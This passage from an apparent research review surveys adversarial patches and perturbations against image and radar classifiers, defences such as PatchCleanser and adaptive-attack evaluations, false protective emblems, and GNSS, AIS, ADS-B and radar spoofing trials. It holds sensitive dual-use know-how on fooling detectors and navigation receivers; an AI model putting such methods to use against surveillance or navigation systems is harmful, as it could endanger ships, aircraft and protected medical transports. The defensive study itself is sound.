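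This kind of attack needs access to the image file or the link that carries it. An adversary who controls only the vehicle has to change its radar echoes, which depend on its shape, material and angle to the radar. Metal corners reflect strongly back towards the radar, while a smooth sloping plate reflects most of the signal elsewhere. A crew can brighten some points with reflectors and darken others with absorbent material, but it cannot set each pixel separately. A strong reflector also brightens neighbouring pixels, and raising it above the ground shifts its position in the image.

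Echoes within one pixel also combine as waves. Suppose two equally strong reflectors share a pixel and the radar has a wavelength of 3 centimetres. If their echoes arrive in step, the combined echo has four times the power of one reflector's. Moving one reflector 7.5 millimetres closer to the radar shortens the round trip by 15 millimetres, half a wavelength, so the echoes cancel. The radar collects its data while moving past, so an arrangement that cancels at one angle may not cancel at another. Darkening a pixel in an image file takes one line of code, but doing it by altering a vehicle could require millimetre precision and knowing the radar's path.

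Researchers can make digital attacks more realistic by allowing only changes that added reflectors could cause. The attacks are still simulated until someone fits the reflectors to a vehicle and images it by radar from several directions. Success rates from altered image files therefore measure how fragile a classifier is, and they overstate what a crew could achieve in the field unless it can reproduce those changes physically or transmit false echoes.

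### Missed, relabelled or labelled as protected

Hiding a vehicle, getting it classified as the wrong type and getting it labelled as protected have different legal and military consequences. The experiments differ in which of these outcomes they could produce.

| Experiment | Object missed | Another label | Protected label | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-printed turtle | Not the aim | Yes, a rifle | Not tested | Photographs of a printed object |
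| Du and colleagues | Yes, on some cars | Not tested | Not tested | Real cars outdoors, from 40 and 60 metres |
| Woo and Lee | Yes | Not tested | Not tested | Digital images; outdoor figures match the 2021 trial |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Yes in simulation; no success in 21 physical pairs | Not reported separately | Not tested | Simulated city; model vehicles |
| Lou and colleagues | Yes, but not counted separately | Counts as a success | Not tested | Simulation; model car |
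| Pixel changes to SAR images | Not possible, since the classifier must choose a label | Yes | Only if the list contains one | Image files |

The aircraft patches are also meant to produce the first outcome. The clearest outdoor result is that a printed patch can lower a detector's score for a real car, sometimes enough that the detector misses it. Du and colleagues used a detector that detected only cars, so it could not have labelled one as an ambulance.

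Making a detector give an object a protected label is harder than making it miss the object. An attacker only has to weaken the detector's response to hide a truck, but to have it labelled an ambulance, the detector must still find the truck and score "ambulance" above every other label, from every angle at which the enemy might look. The turtle experiment shows that a physical object can be made to receive a chosen label at close range, but the classifier did not first have to find the turtle in a wide scene. For most deceivers, painting a cross on the truck would be simpler, and it might also deceive the person who checks the image.

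Hiding an object can also remove protection. A patch that prevented detection of a real red cross would disable the safeguard in Galliott and Scholz's proposed weapon. Someone who wanted the enemy to hit a hospital and be blamed for it would need only to hide the emblem, the simplest of the three outcomes.

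## Tests of detectors for deceptive images

A patch that hides a truck or a red cross from software is visible in the image, so a defender can try to find it or train the model to ignore it. Most published tests of these defences use photographs of people or everyday objects, and only a few use overhead images. None of the tests described here includes a protected emblem.

### Training on attacked images

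In adversarial training, a program computes an attacked image that fools a model, adds it to the training data with its correct label, and adjusts the model until it gives that label. The program then repeats these steps on the adjusted model. Researchers developed the method mainly for attacks that change every pixel slightly, and it protects much less well against a large printed pattern. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, tested a person detector trained this way. Its average precision was 94% when people in the images wore a random pattern and 6% when they wore a pattern computed to defeat the detector.

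Adversarial training also needs a lot of data, and a site may have only a few hundred labelled overhead images. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) replace the computed attacks with image edits that take less computation. They first train a car detector on ordinary images of the site. They then black out everything outside the boxes around the cars and paste patches of random pixels onto the cars, so that the detector has to rely on the rest of each car. Finally, they add the original images back, because otherwise the detector might learn that anything not black is a car.

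The resulting detector had a confidence above 0.90 on clean images. With a patch on the car's roof, its confidence was up to 0.32 higher than with the best rival defences. The tests included patches computed to fool the defended detector itself, and Wang and colleagues report that the gains persisted with printed patches. They did not test partly hidden cars or patches.

### Finding the patch and removing it

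Other defences inspect the image before the detector sees it. They mark a suspicious region, smooth it or paint over it, and pass on the cleaned image. They differ in what they consider suspicious:

- LGS looks for abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels.
- Jedi looks for high entropy, meaning that the pixels in a small window are hard to predict from one another.
- SAC and NAPGuard use a second neural network that has learned from examples what patches look like.
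- NutNet and DIFFender use a generative model, which has learned what ordinary images look like, and mark regions that do not fit.

A related method, FNC, works inside the detector. Patches often produce unusually strong internal responses, so FNC caps them.

Each of these methods assumes something about how a patch looks or what it does to the detector. An attacker who knows the assumption can design a patch to violate it, just as patch designers already avoid unprintable colours.

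### How covering an image can give a guarantee

Certified defences assume only that a patch is no larger than a set size, and they do not have to recognise it. Some can prove that no such patch would change the model's output on a given image. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) does this by covering parts of the image in two rounds.

Take an image of a truck, divided into six vertical strips, and suppose an attacker controls any two neighbouring strips. The defence covers two neighbouring strips at a time, which gives five possible masks, and one of them always hides the whole patch. If the patch is on strips 3 and 4 and makes the model answer "ambulance", the first round could look like this:

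| Strips covered | Patch strips still visible | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 | Ambulance |
| 2 and 3 | 4 | Ambulance |
| 3 and 4 | None | Truck |
| 4 and 5 | 3 | Ambulance |
| 5 and 6 | 3 and 4 | Ambulance |

A majority vote would be wrong here, so the defence leaves each mask that produced a minority answer in place and adds each of the five masks in turn. When strips 3 and 4 are covered, the patch is hidden, so the model outputs "truck" all five times. The defence returns "truck" because it accepts a minority answer that stays the same under every second mask.

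The attacker could instead design a patch that misleads the model only when strips 1 and 2 are covered. "Ambulance" is then the minority answer. But one of the second masks covers strips 3 and 4, and the model answers "truck", so the defence discards "ambulance". With no minority answer left, the defence returns the majority answer, "truck". The attacker also cannot make all five first-round answers wrong, because one mask hides the patch completely.

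The proof's one condition is that the model must recognise the truck in the clean image under every combination of two masks. Here there are 15 different masked images, five with a single mask and ten with two different ones. If the model labels all 15 correctly, no patch of two strips can change the final answer, whatever is printed on it and however much the attacker knows about the defence.

Using fewer masks would save computation, but each would have to be larger. Three masks covering strips 1–3, 3–5 and 4–6 would also hide any two-strip patch, and they have only six combinations. However, the first and third together cover the whole image, so the guarantee fails because the model has nothing left from which to recognise the truck.

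### What the guarantee costs

On real photographs, Xiang and colleagues used 36 masks, which makes 666 combinations to check. They tested the defence on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Their best model labelled 84.8% of the images correctly without the defence and 83.9% with it. The guarantee against a square patch covering 2% of the image held for 62.1% of the images. The rest may or may not be vulnerable to such a patch.

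Using fewer masks cut the time per image from 672 to 79 milliseconds, but it also cut the share of images with a guarantee to 44.3%. That share also depends on what the attacker may do:

| Patch the defence must withstand | Images with a guarantee |
|---|---|
| One square, 1% of the image | 66.4% |
| One square, 2% | 62.1% |
| One square, 3% | 59.0% |
| One square, 25% | 20.5% |
| Any rectangle up to 1% | 49.8% |
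| Two squares of 1% each | 45.8% |

The last two figures come from a sample of 500 images. The guarantee against a single square patch covering 1% of the image held for 68.2% of that sample. The guarantee does not apply if the real patch is larger than the defender assumed. This matters for vehicles because a roof patch that covers a tiny part of an overhead scene can cover much of the image once software has cropped it around the vehicle.

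The percentages also describe a test set, not a particular new image. Checking the condition requires a clean image and its correct label, and a surveillance system has neither. *MRCert* (2026) tries to certify images after deployment, when they may already contain a patch. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to images with several labels and still treats PatchCleanser as the best certified defence for images with one label.

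### Comparing frames, viewpoints and sensors

A surveillance drone usually records many images of the same vehicle, and a patch may not work in all of them. The decal that Shrestha and colleagues simulated worked far better from low heights than from high ones. Software that tracked the vehicle from both would often miss it in the low images but detect it in the high ones, which would be a reason to look more closely.

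Comparing frames helps less if they are nearly identical. If a patch worked in 70% of frames and each frame were independent, it would work in five consecutive frames only 17% of the time. But successive video frames show almost the same view, so a patch that works in the first is likely to work in the next four. Changing the angle or distance therefore helps more than recording for longer.

A second type of sensor makes the attacker's task harder, since a colour pattern has almost no effect on radar and may not show up in a thermal image. If a thermal camera detects a warm engine where the colour camera's software finds no vehicle, a patch is one possible explanation. But a genuine red cross can also be invisible in a thermal image, so its absence is not evidence of forgery.

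### Eleven defences on the same images

Researchers usually test a new defence on attacks and images they chose themselves, which makes results hard to compare. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 11 defences under the same conditions. They used 13 attack methods and 11 object detectors to produce 94 patches, and applied these to photographs of people, 94,000 images in all. The table shows average precision, in percent, for detecting people the patches were meant to hide. It leaves out the two certified defences, which Zheng and colleagues tested separately.

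| Defence | What it looks for | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7 | – |
| NutNet | Regions unlike ordinary images | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | Regions that differ from their surroundings | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | Learned examples of patches | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | Abrupt pixel differences | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Adyolo | Learned examples of patches | 63.1 | 26.6 |
| SAC | Learned examples of patches | 60.9 | 20.6 |
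| Jedi | High entropy | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| Zmask | Over-active internal features | 56.7 | 6.4 |
| DIFFender | Regions unlike ordinary images | 56.2 | 12.0 |

All nine defences helped on average, but the last column matters more against an attacker who can choose the patch. PAD took about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video, while NutNet took about 70 milliseconds.

The two certified defences performed worse than the best of these. Against a single patch from one existing attack method, the detector YOLOv3 reached an average precision of about 69% with the certified defences, compared with 87% with NutNet. This comparison does not measure their main advantage, protection against attacks that nobody has designed yet.

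Locating a patch accurately did not ensure a good defence. NAPGuard outlined patches best, but NutNet enabled the detector to find more of the people the patches had hidden. PAD was among the best defences on digital images, but it fell behind several others when the researchers printed 30 of the patches and photographed them with a phone. It still found the printed patches, but it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them from the image.

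Patches that look like natural pictures, such as a dog, were the hardest to remove. Against one method of making them, SAC left average precision unchanged and DIFFender lowered it by 6 points. These patches were also weaker attacks, since undefended detectors still reached an average precision of 73%, about twice the figure for computed patterns that look like noise.

Zheng and colleagues traced the difficulty to the defences' training data, which contained few patches of this kind. Retraining three defences on the new images raised their average precision by a mean of 15 points. The gain did not always extend to patch types missing from the training images. On one such type, SAC improved from 4% to 71%, but Adyolo only from 18% to 22%.

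### Attacks that take the defence into account

Many defences did well when first published because their designers had tested them against attackers who did not know the defence existed. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner re-examined ten detectors from seven recent papers. They distinguished an attacker unaware of the detector, one who knows its design but not its exact parameters, and one who knows both.

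Two of the detectors caught at least 98% of altered images of handwritten digits when the attacker did not know about them. To attack one, Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and the detector into a single function, with "altered" as an eleventh label alongside the ten digits. They used an ordinary attack to push images towards a chosen wrong digit and away from "altered". The attack succeeded every time, and the images had to change only about 10% more than in an attack on the classifier alone. A similar attack on the other detector had the same result.

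All ten detectors failed against an attacker who knew exactly how they worked. Five provided no extra protection, three provided a little, and two helped only on simple images. Against an attacker unaware of the detector, six were also much less effective than their designers had believed. On small colour photographs, the two detectors described above could catch 70% of attacks only by flagging 40% of genuine images. An alarm at those rates multiplies the odds that an image is an attack by 1.75, compared with 18 for the detector in the ambulance calculation.

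Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend that testers design their attack after the defence is final and use everything known about the defence. They also recommend trying several attacks and counting the best result for each image. If one attack works on half the images and a second works on the other half, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can try both always succeeds.

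By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test of some kind. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences and circumvented all of them using only known tools. They found that designers often reused an attack that had worked on an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Other designers tested their defences with attacks that optimised a quantity not reliably linked to success, so even perfect optimisation could have failed to break the defence.

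One of the 13 defences changed the network so that tiny changes to an image made the network's internal activity jump. Attackers normally calculate which way to adjust each pixel, and the jumps made that calculation useless. This stops the standard attack, but the model still gets some images wrong, and attackers can search for those by observing only its outputs.

### Whether newer defences hold up

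The same caution applies to the results of Zheng and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks bypassed SAC easily but had little effect on PAD. The researchers attribute PAD's resistance to a complex component that makes the attack hard to optimise, and DIFFender's partial resistance to its use of randomness. Earlier studies had repeatedly found ways around both obstacles, so although PAD may be secure, a better attack might still defeat it.

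*DisPatch* (2025) reports that a detector using its defence kept an average precision of more than 84% under adaptive attack. The simulated attacker's objective included an extra term that rewarded patches for evading the defence. Patches that evaded it became worse at hiding people, which suggests a trade-off for the attacker. But Tramèr and colleagues advise against such extra terms when the whole defence can be attacked directly, so a stronger test could produce a different result.

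Zhang and colleagues found that the protection FNC gives a detector depends on the size of the patch and whether the attacker knows about the defence. With a patch of the usual size, a detector defended by FNC had an average precision above 53%, compared with 37% for the undefended detector. When they made the patch 1.5 times as wide and designed it with FNC in mind, the defence no longer made any difference. The defended detector still scored over 60% against equally large patches from an attacker unaware of FNC.

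They then computed one pattern against several defended detectors at once and printed it on a shirt and trousers. Two people wore the clothes and turned in a circle in front of a camera. The undefended detector missed them in 96% of images, and each of nine defended versions missed them in at least 64%. A vehicle has more surface for a pattern than a person does. Lou and colleagues' camouflage covers most of a car, but nobody appears to have tested it against these nine defences.

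*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) reports better results with a defence that combines a new filter with adversarial training. The defence kept average precision at 89% or more against natural-looking patches, the kind that had defeated most of the defences in the 2025 comparison. Other researchers found the weaknesses of earlier defences through years of attacks, which this one has not yet faced.

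### Detecting an altered image and classifying it correctly

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that for many attacks, noticing that something is wrong with an image is nearly as hard as working out what it really shows.

Suppose a detector labels an image correctly and, for every altered version within a distance ε, either gives the right label or rejects the image. Distance here measures how much the pixels differ. An attacker then changes the original by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts the altered image, its label is right. If the detector rejects it, a search of all images within ε/2 of the altered one will find at least one that the detector accepts, because the original is among them. Any image found this way is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of the original, so the detector's label for it must also be right.

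A detector that works up to distance ε can therefore be turned into a classifier that gives the right answer up to ε/2. This resembles the argument that an error-correcting code can correct half as many errors as it can detect.

A detector's reported accuracy implies that a classifier could be equally accurate against changes half as large, so researchers can check whether the reported result is plausible. One detector's reported accuracy was 75% against changes of up to 2.9 on a standard scale. That would imply a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of up to 1.45, but the best classifier known managed 30%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Most of the detectors' designers had not tested them on adaptive attacks.

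The result does not prove that those 12 claims are false, because the classifier it implies would have to search through all nearby images, which would take far too long in practice. Tramèr replies that a shortage of data, rather than of computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers, and that a classifier this robust would be surprising even if it were slow.

The theorem also does not cover patches, because the size of a patch does not behave like a distance. Suppose image B differs from image A by a small patch in the top left corner, and image C differs from B by a small patch in the bottom right. Both changes are small, but a single patch that turned A into C would have to cover nearly the whole image. The proof fails for patches because it relies on two small changes adding up to no more than a moderate one.

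For patches there is only a rough comparison, in which detecting a patch was not much easier than labelling the image correctly despite it. Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser, which has to label the image correctly, alongside Minority Reports, which only has to raise an alarm. Against a patch covering 2% of the image, Minority Reports guaranteed protection for up to 74% of images, compared with about 62% for PatchCleanser. But when Minority Reports was adjusted so that both defences labelled about 84% of clean images correctly, its figure fell to about 60%.

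### Tests of military systems

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has run two programmes on the problem. GARD, short for Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, funded research on defences in general. Under SABER, the newer programme, DARPA is building a team of attackers to test AI on military vehicles and aircraft. According to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*, SABER covers autonomous air and ground systems that could enter service within one to three years.

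DARPA started SABER because researchers have shown most attacks on AI only in the laboratory, according to its *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). SABER's attackers will have to deal with several sensors at once. The ground vehicle carries colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and the drone carries colour and thermal cameras, according to the programme's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). The tests will also give attackers different amounts of information about the system, much as Carlini and Wagner did in 2017.

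SABER does not appear to have published any test results. AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics, described a plan for four months of preparation, followed by nine months with four exercises. DARPA was still awarding contracts in 2026. A $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems was reported in February, and in May Kitware (2026) announced a two-year contract that includes field tests. It is therefore not publicly known how well any of these defences would protect a fielded system.

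### Why a well-painted false cross passes

In all these experiments, the pattern conceals the correct answer, such as that the object with a patch on its roof is a car. A false red cross on a military truck poses a different problem, because software can correctly identify a truck with a red cross and still misclassify it as a medical vehicle.

An image of a false red cross lacks most of the signs that patch detectors look for. Its entropy is low, since a window split evenly between flat red and flat white has 1 bit per pixel, compared with 8 for a window with 256 equally common colours. The cross does have sharp edges, but so does every genuine one. It also resembles ordinary images, because photographs of real ambulances contain the same emblem.

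An ordinary picture can disrupt a model more than a computed pattern does. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) describes tests of a model that controls a robot arm from camera images. Placing a plain picture of a robot gripper in the scene cut the robot's success rate to 30% in one setting and 4% in another, while a computed patch cut it only to 47% and 26%. The researchers' defence raised success against the gripper picture to 46% and 34%, but they had trained its detector on examples of that picture. A detector trained in the same way on red crosses would also flag real ambulances.

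Masking has the same problem, but more severely. Suppose a genuine ambulance looks exactly like a military truck except for a cross on strip 3 of the six-strip image. The two masks that cover strip 3 produce the answer "truck", and the other three produce "ambulance". In the second round, the answer stays "truck" whichever additional mask is applied, so the defence returns "truck". The defence is designed to stop any small region from deciding the answer, but an emblem is a small region that should decide it. It would therefore resist a false cross only by ignoring every cross. Training a model to ignore whatever lies on a vehicle's roof, as *ARMOR* does for cars, could have a similar effect.

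Software might still catch careless forgeries, such as a cross in the wrong place or with arms of unequal length. But medics sometimes have to improvise their emblems, so a strict check would also reject some real ones. If the forger has copied the marking well, the image alone limits how accurate any detector can be. Suppose one in ten marked trucks of a certain type is false and all of them look the same. Software that accepts every cross as real will misclassify 10% of the trucks, and no other rule that uses only the image can do better.

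## Experiments with false radio and radar signals

If an image cannot show whether a red cross is genuine, a defender needs other evidence, much of which arrives by radio. A medical aircraft broadcasts its identity and its position, which it gets from satellite navigation, and radar can confirm that something is there. A deceiver can falsify the broadcast, the navigation signal and the radar signal.

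### Position from arrival times

In global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS and Galileo, each satellite broadcasts the time and its orbit. The receiver calculates its distance to each satellite from how long the signal took to arrive. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a timing error of one microsecond in one signal shifts the measured distance to that satellite by about 300 metres.

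The receiver's own clock is not accurate enough for this, so its error becomes a fourth unknown alongside the three coordinates. For satellite i, the measured distance is

ρᵢ = dᵢ + cb,

where dᵢ is the true distance, c the speed of light and b the receiver's clock error. Four satellites give four equations, enough to find the position and b. A delay common to all signals changes only b. To move the position, a forger has to change the delays relative to one another so that they fit a single false place. If only one signal is wrong, a receiver that sees five or more satellites can notice that the equations disagree. If the forger has computed the whole set for one false place, they agree.

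Computing such a set is feasible because the format of civil signals is public and most of them carry no proof of origin (Galileo's signed navigation messages are an exception). Bhatti and Humphreys point out in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* that military GPS signals are unpredictable by design. The trials below therefore provide little evidence about receivers that use only military signals.

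### Gradual takeover and replay

Spoofing means sending a receiver false signals that it accepts as real. A receiver tracks each satellite by comparing the incoming signal with its own copy and continually shifting the copy to keep the best fit. In a gradual takeover, the false signals at first coincide with the real ones. Once they are slightly stronger, the receiver's copy follows them, and the spoofer slowly changes their timing. The receiver never loses its signal, and its calculated position never jumps.

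The false signals have to line up with the real ones at the victim's antenna, which is difficult if the victim is moving or the forger does not know the victim's exact position. *Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services* (2025) reports that a seamless takeover of a smartphone was hard to achieve. A cruder attack first makes the receiver lose the real signals, but the receiver could treat that interruption as a warning.

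In replay, or meaconing, the forger records real signals in one place and rebroadcasts them in another. Each signal carries the delay it had at the recording antenna, plus an extra delay that is the same for all of them. In the equation above, the extra delay becomes part of b, so the receiver calculates the position of the recording antenna and sets its clock late. A signature on the satellite's message would still be valid, because the satellite did send it. *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) lists replay among the attacks that remain possible when signals are authenticated.

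### A drone and a yacht

In June 2012, a University of Texas team invited by the US Department of Homeland Security took over the GPS receiver of its own small drone at White Sands, New Mexico. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes how false signals made the hovering drone descend to compensate for a rise that had not happened. A safety pilot stood by to keep it under control.

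The drone measured its height with an altimeter instead of GPS. But its software used vertical speed from GPS to predict the height between altimeter readings, so false GPS signals still misled it. A second sensor therefore protects against false signals only to the extent that the software keeps it separate from the first.

The team controlled the drone in three dimensions for short periods. Longer, precise control is much harder because the forger has to know the drone's true position to within metres at every moment and predict how its autopilot will react. Making the drone crash is easier than controlling it this way.

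A year later the team repeated the experiment on a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, with the crew's consent. The false signals made the yacht appear to drift sideways at half a metre per second, as if in a current. The captain steered to correct the apparent drift, which took the yacht off its real course. After 200 metres the team increased the drift to 2 metres per second.

Bhatti and Humphreys afterwards ran a detector on the yacht's logs. It predicts the next position by dead reckoning, from the last position, the compass heading and the speed through the water, and compares the prediction with GPS. Its test value is

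q = νᵀS⁻¹ν,

where ν is the difference between the two positions and S describes how much that difference normally varies. Without spoofing, the chance that q exceeds a threshold λ is e^(−λ/2). For a test every 250 seconds and one false alarm a month, λ comes to about 18.5, so the difference has to be more than four times its normal spread.

Tests must be far enough apart for the drift to build up between them, but close enough together that the attacker cannot finish first. For a safe corridor of 200 metres on either side, the researchers calculated that the best interval was 250 seconds, at which the worst-case attack would still go undetected about 90% of the time. At half a metre per second, the yacht was 200 metres off course in under seven minutes, which allowed only one or two tests.

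The detector missed the slow stage entirely. In four of five runs it caught the faster stage before the yacht was 700 metres off course, but the five runs differed only in the timing of the tests, so they amount to one trial analysed five times. The yacht's speed log was broken, so the detector assumed a constant 15 knots. A working log might have helped somewhat, though Bhatti and Humphreys doubt that any detector using a ship's usual navigation sensors could reliably catch such a slow drift in time. In open water, if the ship can safely be 7 kilometres off course, they calculate that the risk of missing a plausible attack is near zero.

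A backup GPS receiver would have received the same false signals. Comparing the radar image of a coastline with the chart would be a better check, but the two often match poorly even in normal conditions, and many crews don't rely on the comparison. Crews also explain away warnings. In a 1995 accident that involved no deception, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket after its GPS antenna cable came loose and its displayed position drifted 31 kilometres from its actual position. The crew had misidentified one buoy and ignored the absence of another.

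### Open-air tests in Norway

Because transmitting false satellite signals is normally illegal, researchers have few outdoor recordings. The main exception is Jammertest, an annual exercise on the Norwegian island of Andøya. *Complexity-Scalable Direct Geolocation and Cancellation of Terrestrial GNSS Jammers* (2026) explains that the exercise is useful because researchers know where every transmitter is and what it sends, which they rarely know about a real incident. The 2025 schedule, reproduced in *Analyzing and Characterizing Multi-Source Interference Effects at Jammertest Norway 2025* (2026), included tests that spoofed several satellite systems at once, so comparing GPS with Galileo would not necessarily have exposed the false signals.

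A receiver's own estimate of its accuracy is not a reliable warning of spoofing either. *A Conditional Timing Protection Level* (2026) analyses recordings from the 2024 exercise. During a live spoofing attack, the receiver's reported time uncertainty never exceeded 51 nanoseconds, equivalent to about 15 metres. Such an estimate probably reflects how consistent the signals are with one another, and a competent forger makes the false signals consistent.

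The 2024 exercise also disrupted both the timing of mobile-phone base stations and the crowd-sourced databases that phones use to locate themselves, according to *Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services*. The sources a phone might use to check its GPS position could therefore have been unreliable at the same time as GPS itself.

### Ships and aircraft that need not exist

Ships broadcast their identity, position and course over a radio system called AIS, and aircraft use a similar one called ADS-B. In AIS, the identity is a number that the sender writes into the message. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that nothing in the message proves the number is genuine. A transmitter on land can therefore announce a ship that does not exist or use a real ship's number. A forger can inject fake ADS-B messages in the same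 way. *Toward Realization of Low-Altitude Economy Networks* (2025) describes a proposal to sign ADS-B messages, but notes that it would require changes to the protocol and significant changes to existing aircraft and air traffic systems.

A ship or aircraft can also broadcast a false position without its crew intending to. AIS and ADS-B normally take the position from the vehicle's GNSS receiver, so anyone who spoofs the receiver also falsifies the broadcast. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026) measures this effect in ship traffic worldwide. It could endanger real medical transports. For example, a hospital ship whose receiver was spoofed could appear to be off its announced route and look like an impostor.

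Several ground stations can check an aircraft's position by comparing when the same message reaches each of them, a method called multilateration. Suppose two stations are 30 kilometres apart and a message gives the aircraft's position as midway between them. The message should reach both stations at the same time. If it comes from a transmitter beside the first station, it reaches the second station 100 microseconds later. This method exposes both an invented aircraft and a real one with a spoofed receiver, but it requires closely synchronised clocks. If the stations set their clocks by GNSS, the same forger may be able to disturb the clocks too.

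### Echoes of targets that are not there

A radar measures distance by timing a pulse's round trip, so each microsecond of delay corresponds to 150 metres. If a device records the pulse and returns it 10 microseconds later, the echo seems to come from 1.5 kilometres behind the device. Lengthening the delay from pulse to pulse makes the false target appear to move away. Changing the frequency slightly imitates the Doppler shift, the change in frequency that a moving object causes and that the radar uses to calculate speed.

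Radars find weak echoes by comparing what they receive with the pulse they sent. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) explains that random noise matches the pulse poorly and spreads out, whereas a returned copy matches almost perfectly and produces a sharp peak. The software that follows usually receives only a list of detections, each with a distance, direction, speed and strength, and does not examine the pulse. A tracking program joins detections that fit a plausible path, and a classification model may then use the track's speed and strength to label it, for example as an aircraft. If the false echoes are consistent, both programs can work correctly and still report an aircraft that is not there.

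Inconsistencies can reveal false echoes. If a target's echo delays show it receding at 100 metres per second while its Doppler shift indicates 20 metres per second, at least one of the two is false. False targets from a single device also tend to lie in the same direction. A radar that varies its pulses can reject copies of earlier ones.

Some radars use a learned model to recognise deception, and an attacker may try to mislead that model too by adding a computed disturbance to the returned pulse. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* describes how the disturbance spoils the match with the original pulse, which weakens the false target, and raises the background noise, which can set off the radar's own alarms. A disturbance that works on a stored recording may therefore fail to deceive a real radar, much as altered pixels in a SAR image may be impossible to reproduce with a real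 vehicle.

### What can give a false signal away

Most checks look for a physical property that the forger did not reproduce. None works against every forgery.

| Check | What it can expose | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Signal power | False satellite signals much stronger than real ones | The false signals are only slightly stronger |
| Signal shape | A real and a false signal that overlap | Reflections from buildings or water look similar |
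| Direction of arrival | Signals from "different satellites" that all come from one place | The receiver has no suitable antenna, or the forger uses several transmitters |
| Doppler shift | A satellite, aircraft or radar target whose frequency does not fit its motion | The forger calculates the matching shift |
| Clock consistency | A replay that sets the receiver's clock back | The error grows no faster than the clock's normal drift |
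| Inertial sensors or dead reckoning | A change of position that the vehicle's own sensors did not register | The drift is slow enough to pass for sensor error or a current |
| Transmitter fingerprint | An unfamiliar transmitter that uses a known identity | The fingerprint changes, or the forger uses the genuine transmitter |
| Learned classifier | Patterns like those in its training data | The attack or the surroundings are new |

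Shepard and colleagues explain that the first two checks support each other. A power meter discourages the forger from drowning out the real signals, so they remain as a distortion that the second check can look for.

Bhatti and Humphreys consider a two-antenna receiver especially promising for ships. A signal reaches the two antennas at slightly different moments, depending on its direction, so the delay differs between real satellites, which are spread across the sky. The extra size and cost matter less on a ship than on a small drone.

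### Recognising the transmitter

Even transmitters of the same model have slightly different flaws, for example in their exact frequency, and these flaws leave a fingerprint on every signal a transmitter sends. Changing the identity number in a message does not change the fingerprint.

Abdul Razak and colleagues recorded ships in the Istanbul Strait over 13 days in September 2026. They trained a neural network to distinguish 35 ships, then tested it at least ten days later on those ships and about 30 others. Their detector measures how much each message differs from the known fingerprints and adds up the evidence over up to 50 messages, or two to eight minutes of traffic.

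An alarm threshold that the researchers had set for 5% false alarms produced 20.9% ten days later because the fingerprints had shifted. After they reset it using the first few hours of new traffic from known ships, the detector caught 88.8% of unknown transmitters with 5.3% false alarms. But the reset is reliable only if nobody was forging messages during those hours, since forged messages would have raised the threshold. Even in a best-case calculation, the detector would catch only 63.7% of unknown transmitters with 1% false alarms.

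At a false alarm rate of 5.3%, an alarm multiplies the odds that a transmitter is unknown by about 17, close to the factor of 18 for the detector in the ambulance example. Because the rate applies to each block of 50 messages, a genuine ship would set off a false alarm on average once every 40 minutes to two and a half hours.

Abdul Razak and colleagues also compare each message with the fingerprint of the ship it names, because checking only whether a transmitter is known cannot catch a known ship that uses another's number. This second test caught 98.4% of such swaps, with 4.9% false alarms. It caught only 58% when an unknown ship used the number of the ship whose fingerprint was most like its own. The researchers simulated the forgeries by assigning false numbers to recordings of real ships. They did not test a forger who imitates another transmitter's flaws.

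A defender could keep a similar library for medical aircraft, but would need earlier recordings of each one. A genuine medical aircraft on its first flight in the area would count as unknown, and treating "unknown" as "false" would put it at risk. A real medical aircraft loaded with munitions would pass both tests.

### Learned detectors and unfamiliar attacks

Researchers can compare detectors for GNSS spoofing on two shared collections of recordings, one from Texas and one from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. *Meta-Learning Based Radio Frequency Fingerprinting for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (Marata, Sankari and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier model by Iqbal and colleagues was more than 99% accurate on recordings similar to its training data, but only 44% accurate on an unfamiliar one from the Texas collection. That is worse than random guessing if half of the unfamiliar recording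 was genuine.

Marata and colleagues' own model exceeded 99% on every recording they tested, including that one, but it first adapts to a small labelled sample of the new attack, so someone must already have recognised the attack. The recordings also provided only a minute each of genuine and spoofed signal, cut into 4-millisecond pieces. Pieces from the same minute are probably very similar, so the test is easier than detecting the same kind of attack on another day. The paper gives no separate false-alarm rate. At 250 pieces a second, an error on just 1% of genuine pieces would mean two or three false alarms every second unless the software combined results from several pieces.

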